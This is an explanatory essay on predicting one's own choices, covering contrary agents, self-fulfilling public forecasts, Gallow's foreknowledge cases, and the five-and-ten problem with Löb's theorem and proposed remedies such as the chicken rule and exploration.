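Hieronymi argues against the idea that predicting and deciding belong to different "standpoints", so that combining them is illicit or a sign of bad faith. She traces this idea to Kant, who tried to reconcile science with human freedom by arguing that scientific methods can't give us knowledge of the rational will at work. Philosophers who now speak of standpoints have mostly abandoned the metaphysics that went with his argument, and Hieronymi thinks the remaining metaphor confuses more than it clarifies.

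Suppose a colleague of the professor's has accepted forty reviews and written every one on time. The editor invites her to write another, and she thinks it well worth doing. She is as sure that she will write it as she is of almost anything about next month, so she books a holiday for the week after the deadline. It would be strange to accuse her of bad faith. Yet she is predicting her own free action from her record, just as the professor is. She also still has to decide to start work when the time comes, however good her record is.

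If predicting your own free actions were wrong in itself, she would be as much at fault as he is. The comparison suggests that his problem is the conflict between what he expects to do and what he thinks he should do. A defender of separate standpoints could answer that she isn't consulting her record. She may say "I'll write it" because she sees good reason to, just as the guest at the bed and breakfast answered the question about toast by deciding. When her record and her reasons agree, it is hard to tell which one her answer comes from. But the holiday booking is easier to explain if her record plays some part, since she would hesitate to book it if she had missed half her deadlines, however good her reasons for writing this review.

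The professor also needs both kinds of thinking, at different times. His record is relevant when he answers the editor and when he sets the size of the forfeit. He should trust that record, three reviews written out of ten, over his feeling that this time will be different, since psychologists have found that people often predict their own behaviour badly. If he accepts, he has to decide on Friday whether to write. The seven reviews he never wrote are not a reason to go for a walk instead, just as folding queens ten times was no reason to fold them again.

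## A prediction told to the person it is about

The editor can estimate from the professor's record that he probably won't write the review. As long as she keeps the estimate to herself, it has no effect on him. If she tells him, he may be provoked into writing it, or he may decide there is no point in trying, and either reaction changes the chance she was estimating. She can also reveal her forecast without saying anything. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a bad driver. The driver realises the agent expects him to have another accident and may start driving more carefully.

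### Doing the opposite

The extreme case is someone who always does the opposite of what he is told he will do. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell calls him Bob. Suppose Bob is about to turn his head left or right, and a forecaster has to tell him which way he will turn it.

1. If she announces "left", he turns right, and her forecast is false.
2. If she announces "right", he turns left, and her forecast is false.
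3. He has to turn one way or the other, so she has no other yes-or-no forecast to try. Whichever she announces will be wrong.

She may still know exactly what Bob will do. If she has decided to announce "left", she can write "right" on a card beforehand and seal it in an envelope, and the card will be correct. But she can't read it out to him without making it wrong. More facts about Bob or a faster computer wouldn't help, because her announcement is one of the causes of what he does, and she has to decide what to say before she can predict him.

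Bob's wish to be contrary also has to outweigh his preference for red wine. Suppose red wine is worth 5 to him and white is worth 4, and that proving a forecaster wrong is worth an extra u. If she announces "red", he gets 5 by ordering red and 4 + u by ordering white, so he defies her only if u is more than 1. If u is 0.5, he orders red whatever she says, and she can announce "red" and be right.

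The forecaster could say "you will do the opposite of what I tell you", which is true but doesn't name a direction. If Bob had a hundred options instead of two, knowing that he will avoid the one she names would still leave ninety-nine. When there are only two directions and two forecasters each announce a different one, one of them will be right, because Bob can't defy both.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

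The philosopher Karl Popper published an early argument of this kind in 1950, about a forecaster that is part of the physical world, such as a computer. To predict its own future, the computer would need a full description of itself, including the calculation it is doing, but each step of the calculation makes that description out of date. According to Takács, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from the work of Kurt Gödel, the logician who proved that some statements in arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved within a given consistent system. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future. Popper's argument doesn't require an agent that tries to defy the prediction, but it also doesn't rule out a second computer predicting the first.

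Donald MacKay, who worked on the brain, argued in 1960 that before you make a choice, no prediction of it is one that both you and the predictor would be mistaken to reject. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of your brain that you will have porridge for breakfast. If you came to believe her, your brain would no longer be in the state she described. She might allow for this and produce a description that would be accurate if you believed it. But it would be inaccurate if you didn't, so you wouldn't be mistaken to reject it. This applies even if you have no wish to defy the prediction. MacKay's conclusion resembles Velleman's epistemic freedom, though MacKay argued for it from facts about the brain.

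Scriven wanted to show something stronger, that the forecaster couldn't even fill in the card in the envelope. He imagined a chooser who can take any of her options, wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong, knows everything the forecaster knows about her, and has time to draw the same conclusions from it. Suppose this information implies that she will turn left. She can work that out without hearing it from anyone, so she turns right. But then the information implied something false, which true information can't do. So if the information is true, it doesn't imply either direction, and the forecaster can only guess.

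This applies to a poker player who knows that her opponent has studied her. Scriven noted that she could also choose at random among her n options, which would cut a forecaster's chance of success to one in n. But a random choice still sometimes matches the forecast by luck, whereas someone who can reproduce the forecast avoids it every time.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, identifies a gap in the proof, which requires both people to finish their calculations. To predict the chooser, the forecaster has to follow the chooser's reasoning, which includes a copy of the forecaster's own. Suppose each needs one more step than the other has taken. If the forecaster has time for 1,000 steps, the chooser needs 1,001, and against that chooser the forecaster needs 1,002. They can't each have time for more steps than the other. If the forecaster has more, the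 chooser runs out of time before she works out which forecast to defy, and the forecast is correct. If the chooser has more, the forecaster never reaches a forecast.

For any forecaster there could be a chooser able to escape prediction, but there could also be another forecaster able to predict that chooser. Scriven needed a single chooser who escapes every possible forecaster. His proof tacitly assumes that the chooser and the forecaster can both finish their calculations when matched against each other. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and say they can find no reason to accept it. Giving the chooser unlimited time wouldn't make the proof work, because unless the premise is true, two calculators with unlimited time would go on forever.

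They didn't prove that the premise is always false, but Scriven's argument needs it and he gave no support for it. Their objection doesn't affect the simpler result about Bob, because the forecaster tells him her forecast and he has no calculation to finish.

### When Bob predicts himself

In Askell's story, researchers have built a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, including Bob's, provided that he doesn't see the prediction. They then ask it what he will do if they show him its answer. Askell finds three assumptions behind the puzzle:

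- *Prediction*: some process always predicts the result of any process correctly.
- *Rebellion*: some process, given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- *Co-implementation*: the rebellious process can run with the predicting process as one of its parts.

They can't all be true. If the combined process runs, either the prediction is wrong or the rebel complies.

Askell then supposes that Bob and the machine are the same person. Bob is very good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of whatever he finally predicts. If he expects to turn left, he prepares to turn right, notices this, and expects to turn right instead. He can stop before he reaches a final prediction, or reach one and prove it wrong. But Askell suggests that he might also be unable to rebel, because if he can't help forming an accurate prediction in the moment between intending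 to act and acting, he has no time left to defy it. This limit is plausible when Bob is predicting himself, but much less so when he has just read a machine's forecast.

Bob is also an exception to Joyce's rule that how likely you are to do something is never a reason for or against doing it. Askell points out that if Bob enjoys acting against predictions, it isn't a fallacy for him to take them into account, even when they are his own. In the card game you cared only about chips, but Bob also cares whether he does what was predicted.

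The same pattern of argument appears in computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. One proof supposes that such a program, H, exists and builds a contrary program around it. The contrary program takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were run on its own text. If H's answer is "stops", the contrary program runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption.

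The halting problem requires giving up Prediction. Askell notes that Rebellion can't be the assumption at fault, because if H were an ordinary program, the contrary program built from it would be one too. In the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather, people usually give up Rebellion and say that something would stop him. For Bob and the machine, Askell leans towards giving up Prediction and doubts that this should worry anyone much. It may not be surprising that forecasts fail when they affect the events they predict.

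The comparison has a limit, since Turing's result covers every program and puts no bound on how long it may run. Bob has to turn his head within a few seconds. Anyone who knows his rule and what he has heard can predict him easily, just as one can find out what a program does in its first thousand steps by running it. (Programs that try to prove what they themselves will do run into a different problem.)

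### What follows for free will

None of this shows that Bob's choice is free. Imagine a lamp with two buttons, wired so that the one marked "on" switches it off and the one marked "off" switches it on. If you forecast the lamp's state by pressing the matching button, you will always be wrong, even though the lamp has no free will and its wiring determines everything it does.

The argument doesn't refute determinism either, since Bob could be as deterministic as the lamp. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix what happens next. It doesn't imply that anyone can tell Bob in advance what he will do and still be right. Takács argues instead that scientific determinism contradicts itself, because the paradox rules out an all-knowing predictor. That follows if determinism means that someone inside the world could predict everything in it. Scriven thought this definition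 was the mistake. After Bob has turned right, one can explain exactly why he did, even if nobody could have correctly told him beforehand that he would.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write the contrary agent as a program that outputs 1 if a predictor's answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1. They conclude that if people have free will in the sense that conflicts with determinism, it must involve something no program can do, which is in that sense outside physics. The contradiction rules out a predictor that is always right, but it doesn't support their conclusion, because the contrary agent is itself a very simple program that only reverses the predictor's answer.

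Critics of Scriven objected that if we knew everything about a person, that person would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. A forecaster guesses which way he will turn his head and announces it, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess had a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing forecaster would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, yet Scriven was able to disobey every time. This shows that hearing a forecast doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it. He admitted the feat was fairly trivial, and it doesn't show what caused each turn of his head.

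Even if your next act is fully determined and an onlooker knows what it will be, there may be no forecast she could tell you that would still come true. She can avoid this problem by keeping quiet, but you can't keep a forecast of your own next act from yourself.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most people are not like Bob, and a forecaster who knows how they will react can often allow for it. Suppose a pollster announces that a share p of the electorate will vote. People are less inclined to bother when they expect a high turnout, so

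turnout = 0.8 − 0.5p

If she says nothing, 60% will vote. Her private forecast of 0.6 is therefore correct until she publishes it, which reduces turnout to 0.5. If she announces 0.5 instead, turnout is 0.55, and if she announces 0.55, it is 0.525. She needs a forecast equal to the turnout it produces:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.533

This is a fixed point, a prediction that comes true once the people it is about have reacted to it. The Damascus traveller's deliberational equilibrium was also a fixed point, but she was reacting to her own forecast.

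In 1954, two papers showed that, under quite general conditions, some forecast will be correct even after it is announced. One, by the social scientist Herbert Simon, was about election polls. The other, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, used a market price as its main example. Many people had thought that social scientists couldn't publish correct predictions, because the public would react to them. Both papers used Brouwer's theorem, which Arntzenius later applied to deliberation. When the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, the idea is easy to see without the theorem. Let R(p) be the result of announcing p. Since R(p) is also between 0 and 1, R(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the result, then R(p) − p can't jump over zero, so it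 equals zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. In the turnout example, the difference falls from 0.8 at p = 0 to −0.7 at p = 1.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that she must know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe her. Suppose half the electorate ignores her and votes at the rate of 60%. Turnout is then 0.7 − 0.25p, the fixed point is 0.56, and her announcement of 0.533 produces a turnout of about 0.567. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

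A sudden switch can also remove the fixed point. Scriven objected to Simon that voters may react sharply at 50%, where the forecast changes from defeat to victory. Suppose 54% will vote for a candidate if the forecast gives her half the vote or less. If it gives her more than half, some supporters decide she doesn't need their votes, and she gets 46%. No forecast can be correct, because any number above 50% produces 46% and any other number produces 54%. The switch removes the fixed point only if it moves the result across 50%. If fewer supporters deserted the candidate and she got 52%, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

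Askell's Bob is the most extreme version of this electorate. If the machine gives a probability p of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if p is lower, he does. His chance of acting therefore drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5. If he instead used a random device to act with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would be exactly right. Scriven missed this when he suggested that a contrary person could also defy statistical forecasts, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when a forecaster predicted r%. A forecaster who announced 50% would be correct, so to defy her, the person's chance of acting would have to jump at some forecast.

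Large groups may therefore be easier to forecast in public than one determined person. If some supporters desert the candidate at a forecast of 49%, others at 50% and others at 52%, the total changes gradually and there is a fixed point again, at least to within a few votes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims more broadly that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect them. It uses a statistical standard of accuracy, which forecasts meet if a set of tests can't distinguish the forecaster's account of events from the events themselves. This standard is weaker than being right about Bob's next act. For example, if a forecaster told Bob 49% and 51% equally often, he would act half the time, so her forecasts would be right on average even though each pointed to the opposite of what he did.

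### Two forecasts that would both come true

Hearing a forecast sometimes makes people more likely to fulfil it rather than less. Suppose a trainee will work hard and pass an exam if her teacher says she will pass, and will give up and fail if he says she will fail. Both forecasts are fixed points, so the teacher will be right whichever he announces.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose the student's chance of passing becomes 0.8 if the teacher tells her it is at least 0.5, and 0.05 if he tells her it is lower. The fixed points, the forecasts that are accurate once announced, are 0.8 and 0.05. The jump at 0.5 doesn't remove them, because it moves her chance in the same direction as the forecast. Suppose also that her chance would be 0.4 if the teacher said nothing. He can't truthfully announce that figure, because announcing it would reduce her chance to 0.05.

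He can't truthfully announce 0.4, but he could truthfully announce either 0.8 or 0.05. If he chooses 0.8 because passing would be better for her, he says nothing false, but he is deciding as well as predicting. He could leave the decision to her by telling her that she will probably pass if she expects to and almost certainly fail if she doesn't. This seems the most candid answer, and a trainee who understands it has an obvious reason to settle on 0.8. It may not work if her confidence depends on hearing a plain "you'll pass". In that case he can still honestly announce 0.8 if he has good evidence of how she reacts. If he says the same to trainees who will fail whatever they hear, his forecasts will be false, and people will stop believing them.

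Rewarding the teacher for accuracy can make things worse. Suppose his penalty is the square of the gap between his forecast and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. When an announced chance p is correct, his average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8 and about 0.05 for the forecast of 0.05. He would do better by telling the trainee that she will fail, because her failure is easier to predict than her success. In ordinary forecasting this penalty encourages honesty, because the forecast doesn't affect the result. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study an AI system that answers questions and is scored by a rule of this general kind, when its answers influence what happens.

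People's predictions about themselves can also come true because they believe them. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. Someone who thinks she is competent believes she can improve, so she works at it and becomes more competent, while someone who thinks she is incompetent doesn't try and gets worse. The post's advice is to choose the most productive of the beliefs that would make themselves true. That is sensible if the belief really would have this effect, but it is easy to mistake wishful thinking for a belief of this kind. For example, being sure that you can jump a ten-metre gap won't get you across. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly forecasts affect real people.

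### Deciding when you already know the result

The forecasters so far have all worked from evidence about the past. In Gallow (2021), *Decision and Foreknowledge*, the agent hears from an oracle who sees the future much as other people remember the past. Gallow calls the oracle's information foreknowledge because the future events it describes cause it. You don't have to think such an oracle is possible to ask what you should do if you take seriously that you may have met one.

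Some cases are straightforward. A fair coin is about to be tossed, and you can buy a ticket for $50 that pays $150 if the coin lands heads. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. Buying the ticket has no effect on the coin, so you can rely on her prediction and decline the ticket.

In Gallow's harder case, you can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should still take the $100, because the oracle's forecast doesn't change what either choice would get you. If the forecast is right, you will choose badly, but that gives you no reason to take the $1.

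Gallow argues that whether you know you won't take the $100 depends on what you do, so deliberating about taking it is less odd than it can seem. If you take the $1, the oracle was right and you may have known that you wouldn't take the $100. If you take the $100, she was wrong or you have misremembered what she said, so you didn't know. Leaning towards the $100 as you deliberate gives you evidence that you will take it, and so evidence against the forecast. He therefore advises against always taking foreknowledge for granted while deliberating.

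Some figures make this less strange. Suppose the oracle is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that before she spoke you were 99.9% sure you would take the $100. Of 100,000 people like you, 100 take the $1, and she correctly tells 99 of them that they will. The other 99,900 take the $100, and she wrongly tells 999 of them that they will take the $1. Only about 9% of the 1,098 people who hear this forecast actually take the $1. Even a very reliable oracle is probably wrong when she forecasts something so foolish. If you were certain she was never wrong, this explanation wouldn't apply, and you would have to doubt your memory or believe that you were about to throw away $99. Gallow's advice would be the same, but in that case you wouldn't follow it.

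A sensible person who hears that she will take the $1 thus behaves like Bob, though she doesn't want to prove anyone wrong. But if the oracle says she will take the $100, she takes it. Her reaction has one fixed point, the choice she has most reason to make.

Gallow's advice matters more when the oracle describes a result of your choice instead of the choice itself. In a case of Reuben Stern's, you would enjoy smoking, but it causes cancer by blackening the lungs. The oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you should smoke, since you know that the damage will happen whatever you do. Gallow replies that you know the damage will happen, but not that it will happen whatever you do. If almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs, deciding not to smoke gives you good reason to think the oracle was wrong or you misheard her. He suggests imagining a friend who hears the same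 forecast, smokes, and dies of lung cancer. Her choice to smoke caused her death, even though the oracle foresaw the damage.

A favourable forecast can mislead in the same way. Tomorrow you have to fight in a battle, with a 90% chance of surviving in armour and a 10% chance without it. The armour would cost your life's savings, but your life is worth ten times as much to you. The oracle tells you that you will survive. If you are going to buy the armour, it may well be the reason you survive, so the forecast doesn't show that you can do without it.

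Causal decision theory, as Gallow formulates it, gives an unsettled answer here. Let survival be worth 100 and your savings 10, and let c be your credence that you will buy the armour. If you do buy it, you survive without your savings, for a value of 100, and going without would have been worth only 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. If you don't buy it, you survive with your savings, for a value of 110, and buying would have been worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. Averaging over what you expect to do gives

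buying: 100c + 90(1 − c) = 90 + 10c

not buying: 20c + 110(1 − c) = 110 − 90c

Buying is better if c is above 0.2, and not buying is better if it is below 0.2. The option you become confident you will take therefore comes out better in the calculation. This puts you in the trainee's position, except that nobody else chooses the forecast. Gallow thinks you should buy the armour however likely you think you are to buy it.

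## The five-and-ten problem

The trainee who fails because her teacher expects her to would have passed if he had announced that she would pass. A computer program that can prove facts about its own behaviour can make a similar self-fulfilling prediction without a teacher. It proves that if it takes a certain option, the result will be bad. It then avoids that option because of the proof, which makes the if-then statement true.

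The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which a program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write it as two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent can read the code of both programs and tries to get as much money as possible. The problem involves no chance, hidden information or opponent, so the agent only has to work out its own action.

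The agent spends a set time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though anyone who reads the universe's code can see that taking the $10 gets $10.

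### A proof that makes itself true

The problem comes from how the agent's logic treats the word "if". "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. When the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get $10" and "if I take the $10, I get $0" are therefore both true.

Let P be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
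2. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent hasn't taken the $10, so the second half of P is true for want of a case.
5. Therefore, if P has such a proof, P is true.

So far the reasoning is circular and doesn't show that P has a proof. If the agent found no proof, it would take the $10 by default. But the five steps rely only on the code of the two programs, which the agent has, so it can prove the conclusion in step 5. By a theorem of logic, it can then prove P.

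### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is. He proved more generally that if a formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P.

An essay in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are true, everything the system proves is true, so "if P has a proof, then P is true" holds for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove that statement only when it can prove P itself.

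The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then P is true". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence in arithmetic.

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can then prove what L asserts, that if L has a proof, P is true.
2. The system can also check the proof of L, so it can prove that L has a proof.
3. From these two results it can prove P.
4. By assumption, if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
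5. But that is L, and the system can follow the argument up to this point, so L has a proof.
6. From L and the fact that L has a proof, the system can prove P.

The theorem affects any agent that reasons about its own beliefs. Many models of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this. Such an agent knows "if I know P, then P" for every P. If it can also form sentences like L, then by Löb's argument it knows everything, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief both have this kind of problem, and proposes two replacements. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) applies the theorem to rules for accepting claims. A rule accepts any claim for which it can establish "if this rule accepted the claim, the claim would be correct."

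A formal system therefore lacks Velleman's epistemic freedom to choose between two conflicting beliefs when holding either one would make it true. If the system could prove, for each of two conflicting statements, that proving the statement would make it true, it would have to prove both and contradict itself.

### What the search has to be like

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 when it doesn't. A critic in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to a simpler version on similar grounds, arguing that an agent that looks for one odd sentence and acts only on that isn't really looking for the best option. The objection is fair to that version, but an agent that treats the options more evenly can fail too.

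Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that proves a result for each option and then takes the option with the higher proved result. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory.) Two steps of the argument move from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find that proof", and the agent can take those steps only if it knows enough about the order of its search. In particular, it must know that it would find a proof of "if I take 10, I get 0" before a proof of any other result for the $10. Without some such restriction, it could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10, which would be a contradiction.

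Benson-Tilsen worked out how such an agent's choice depends on the true results and on the first result it checks for each option. His theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 bill if it first checks whether the $5 bill gets it 5 and whether the $10 bill gets it 0. If it first checks whether each bill gets it 10, it takes the $10 bill.

Looking for short proofs first is a precaution that works in the simple universe, because the proof that taking 10 gets 10 is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that the genuine proof can easily become longer than the spurious one. Suppose the universe does a long, pointless calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof has to follow the calculation to its end, while the spurious proof can skip it because it relies on the agent never taking the $10. If the calculation ended in a payment of 0, the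 agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

The same post shows that checking each proof for mistakes isn't enough. Its agent receives a proof from another program, confirms that it is valid, and takes the option proved best. The other program looks only for a proof that the $5 option is best. If it finds one, the agent takes the $5, and the claim is vacuously true because the agent never takes the $10. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the other program can steer the agent to the worse option without ever sending an invalid proof.

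The argument also assumes that the program searches long enough to find the proof. Löb's original theorem guarantees a proof but doesn't limit its length, while a real program has to stop searching. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a finite version, which Critch published in 2019. It applies when the search limit is large enough, provided that the system can confirm a proof without an enormous increase in length. The same reasoning can also lead to a good outcome. Suppose a program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other player cooperates. If two copies play each other, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so with a large enough limit each copy finds such a proof and cooperates.

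The post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives reason to doubt that spurious conditionals can be recognised by their proofs, for instance by checking whether a proof first shows that the agent won't take the option. In its example, option 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and option 2 yields 5. The agent takes option 1 only if arithmetic proves that option 1 would yield 10.

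Suppose the agent takes option 1. Arithmetic then contains a proof that option 1 pays 10 and a proof that the agent takes it. Together these prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so arithmetic is inconsistent and option 1 pays 0. This is a short, valid proof of "if I take option 1, I get 0", and it never shows that the agent won't take option 1. It works backwards from the act to what would have to be true for this agent to perform it. But almost everybody believes that arithmetic is consistent, so the natural view is that option 1 would have paid 10.

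### Adding some doubt

An agent that can prove which option it will take violates even the mildest version of Levi's thesis, that you can't be certain of your choice while you are still making it. This certainty also causes a problem for evidential decision theory, because if the agent assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, the probability of any result given that act is 0/0, which is undefined.

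A small amount of doubt makes the division possible, but the answer may be no better. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose it takes the $5 unless a ray has damaged its circuits, and repairing the damage costs $50. Given that it takes the $10, it is almost certainly damaged, so taking the $10 has an expected value of about −$40, much worse than taking the $5.

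This resembles the smoking gene problem, where the act was also evidence of a harmful cause. But whether people had the gene didn't depend on how they reasoned, whereas this agent avoids the $10 only because it reasons this way. If it ordinarily took the $10, doing so would not be evidence of damage. Demski and Garrabrant add that doubt about the situation doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

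### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov devised the best-known remedy, and Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) contains a proof that it works. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that option at once. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".

If the system proved "I won't take the $10", the agent would take the $10 and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths never proves that statement, and the agent can't use the statement to show that taking the $10 gets $0.

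Slepnev used Newcomb's problem as his example. The agent's own program supplies both the prediction and the choice, so the system can prove from the code that taking one box gets $1,000,000 and taking both gets $1,000. If it could also prove that taking one box gets $42, the two results for one box would conflict, and it could prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the rule, the agent would then take one box, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore proves only the sensible results, and the agent takes one box.

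The rule makes the agent a little like the contrary Bob. The agent's own formal system can't prove what the agent will do, but someone who also assumes the system is sound can work it out, like the forecaster with her sealed envelope.

The drawback is that the agent deliberately limits its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory, and he doesn't know whether an agent free to edit its own code would keep the rule. Slepnev's proof also relies on an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a sentence has a proof, which no ordinary program can do. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious version of the rule is to take any option that has probability 0. In one framework, this rule may raise the option's probability only to an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but smaller than every positive fraction.

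Yet something like the chicken rule may be hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen proved that for his simple agents, only one kind of search guarantees the best available result whatever the options lead to. The agent must first check every option for the highest result on the list. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't take an option, that option would then seem to offer the highest result, giving the agent a reason to take it. This has much the same effect as the chicken rule, without a separate instruction.

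An agent with a fixed goal can choose an action without comparing it to the alternatives. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* describes a rule from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff under which an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal. Since the agent then takes the action, the "if" part of the conditional it relied on is true. But if the goal is to get at least $5, an agent following this rule may take the $5 instead of the $10.

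### Trying things at random

Another remedy is to make the agent take each option occasionally and see what happens. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter used for the small probability. An agent that has sometimes taken the $10 and received $10 has evidence against "if I take the $10, I get $0".

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is close to a probabilistic version of the chicken rule. The post *musings on exploration* describes both approaches as exploration, implicit in agents that search for proofs and explicit in agents that use probabilities.

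If the agent takes the $5 at random in 1% of its choices, it loses an average of five cents per choice. That loss is small, but a random act can be ruinous when more is at stake. The agent could explore less often over time, so that its average loss from exploring falls towards zero. But according to *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, the agent is then no longer guaranteed to keep exploring if it has to wait a very long time to learn whether each exploratory step took place.

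A more serious objection is that an act can have different results depending on whether it is a habit or a lapse. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her character or her source code. The interviewer may not predict a theft that she commits at random, and she might go unpunished. But if she were disposed to steal, the interviewer wouldn't hire her.

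Newcomb's problem shows how random experiments can mislead a learner. Suppose an agent nearly always takes one box, and the predictor foresees its habits but not its random lapses. Whenever the agent takes both boxes by chance, it finds the million and the extra thousand, so it learns that taking both pays $1,000 more. Once it regularly takes both, the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent has applied a lesson about unpredictable choices to a predictable one.

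### Conditionals that always have a case

The agent could also ask what any program that takes the $10 would get in this universe, rather than what it would get itself. Some programs do take the $10, so the answer isn't vacuously true. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right values whenever the payoff depends only on the action.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* similarly proposes that the agent consider modified copies of itself, each of which simply takes one of the options. The agent works out which copy does best and takes the same option. Its own decision to take the $5 can't make a statement about the copy that takes the $10 true, so the Löb argument doesn't apply. In a comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a reader compares this proposal with his own idea of erasing some information about the agent, so that several possible agents remain.

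These approaches resemble cutting the arrows into the act in a causal model, and they meet the same difficulty when someone has predicted what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the original program. If the agent changes only the copy that chooses, the contents of the opaque box stay the same and taking both boxes looks better. If it also changes the program the predictor studied, taking one box looks better, but to do this it must already know which parts of the world depend on its code. A commenter on Slepnev's post remarked that if we could find and operate on every instance of the agent, we would already have solved the problem.

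Soares and Fallenstein want a theory of logical counterfactuals, which would describe what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output. Functional decision theory also lacks such a theory. An exact copy's output should change with the agent's, but it is less clear what should happen to the output of a program that only resembles the agent or contains an imperfect model of it. Supposing a different output also violates some law of logic, and they don't know which laws to suspend. They found no satisfactory theory and weren't sure that one exists.

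### Asking about another program

Suppose you have the code of a different program, which always takes the $5, and you wonder what it would have got by taking the $10. You can prove "if it takes the $10, it gets $0", because it never takes the $10. For the same reason, you can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10, or $1 million. You don't need Löb's theorem for any of these proofs, and they don't affect what the program does.

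The conditional's emptiness is therefore a separate fault from the loop. It makes your answer about the other program useless but doesn't harm that program. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's conclusion also determines its action, so an empty conditional costs it $5.

The loop can also make a procedure more reliable about its own choices than about those of a simpler program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that looks for the best possible result first and returns an option that provably leads to it. Suppose the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. If you apply the procedure to a program that always chooses Low, it can prove "if the program chooses Med, it gets 3", because the program never chooses Med. If it checks Med before High, it reports that Med is best. The procedure can't make this mistake when it is choosing for itself. If it could prove that it wouldn't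 choose some option, it could also prove that choosing that option leads to the best result, so it would choose it and contradict its own proof.

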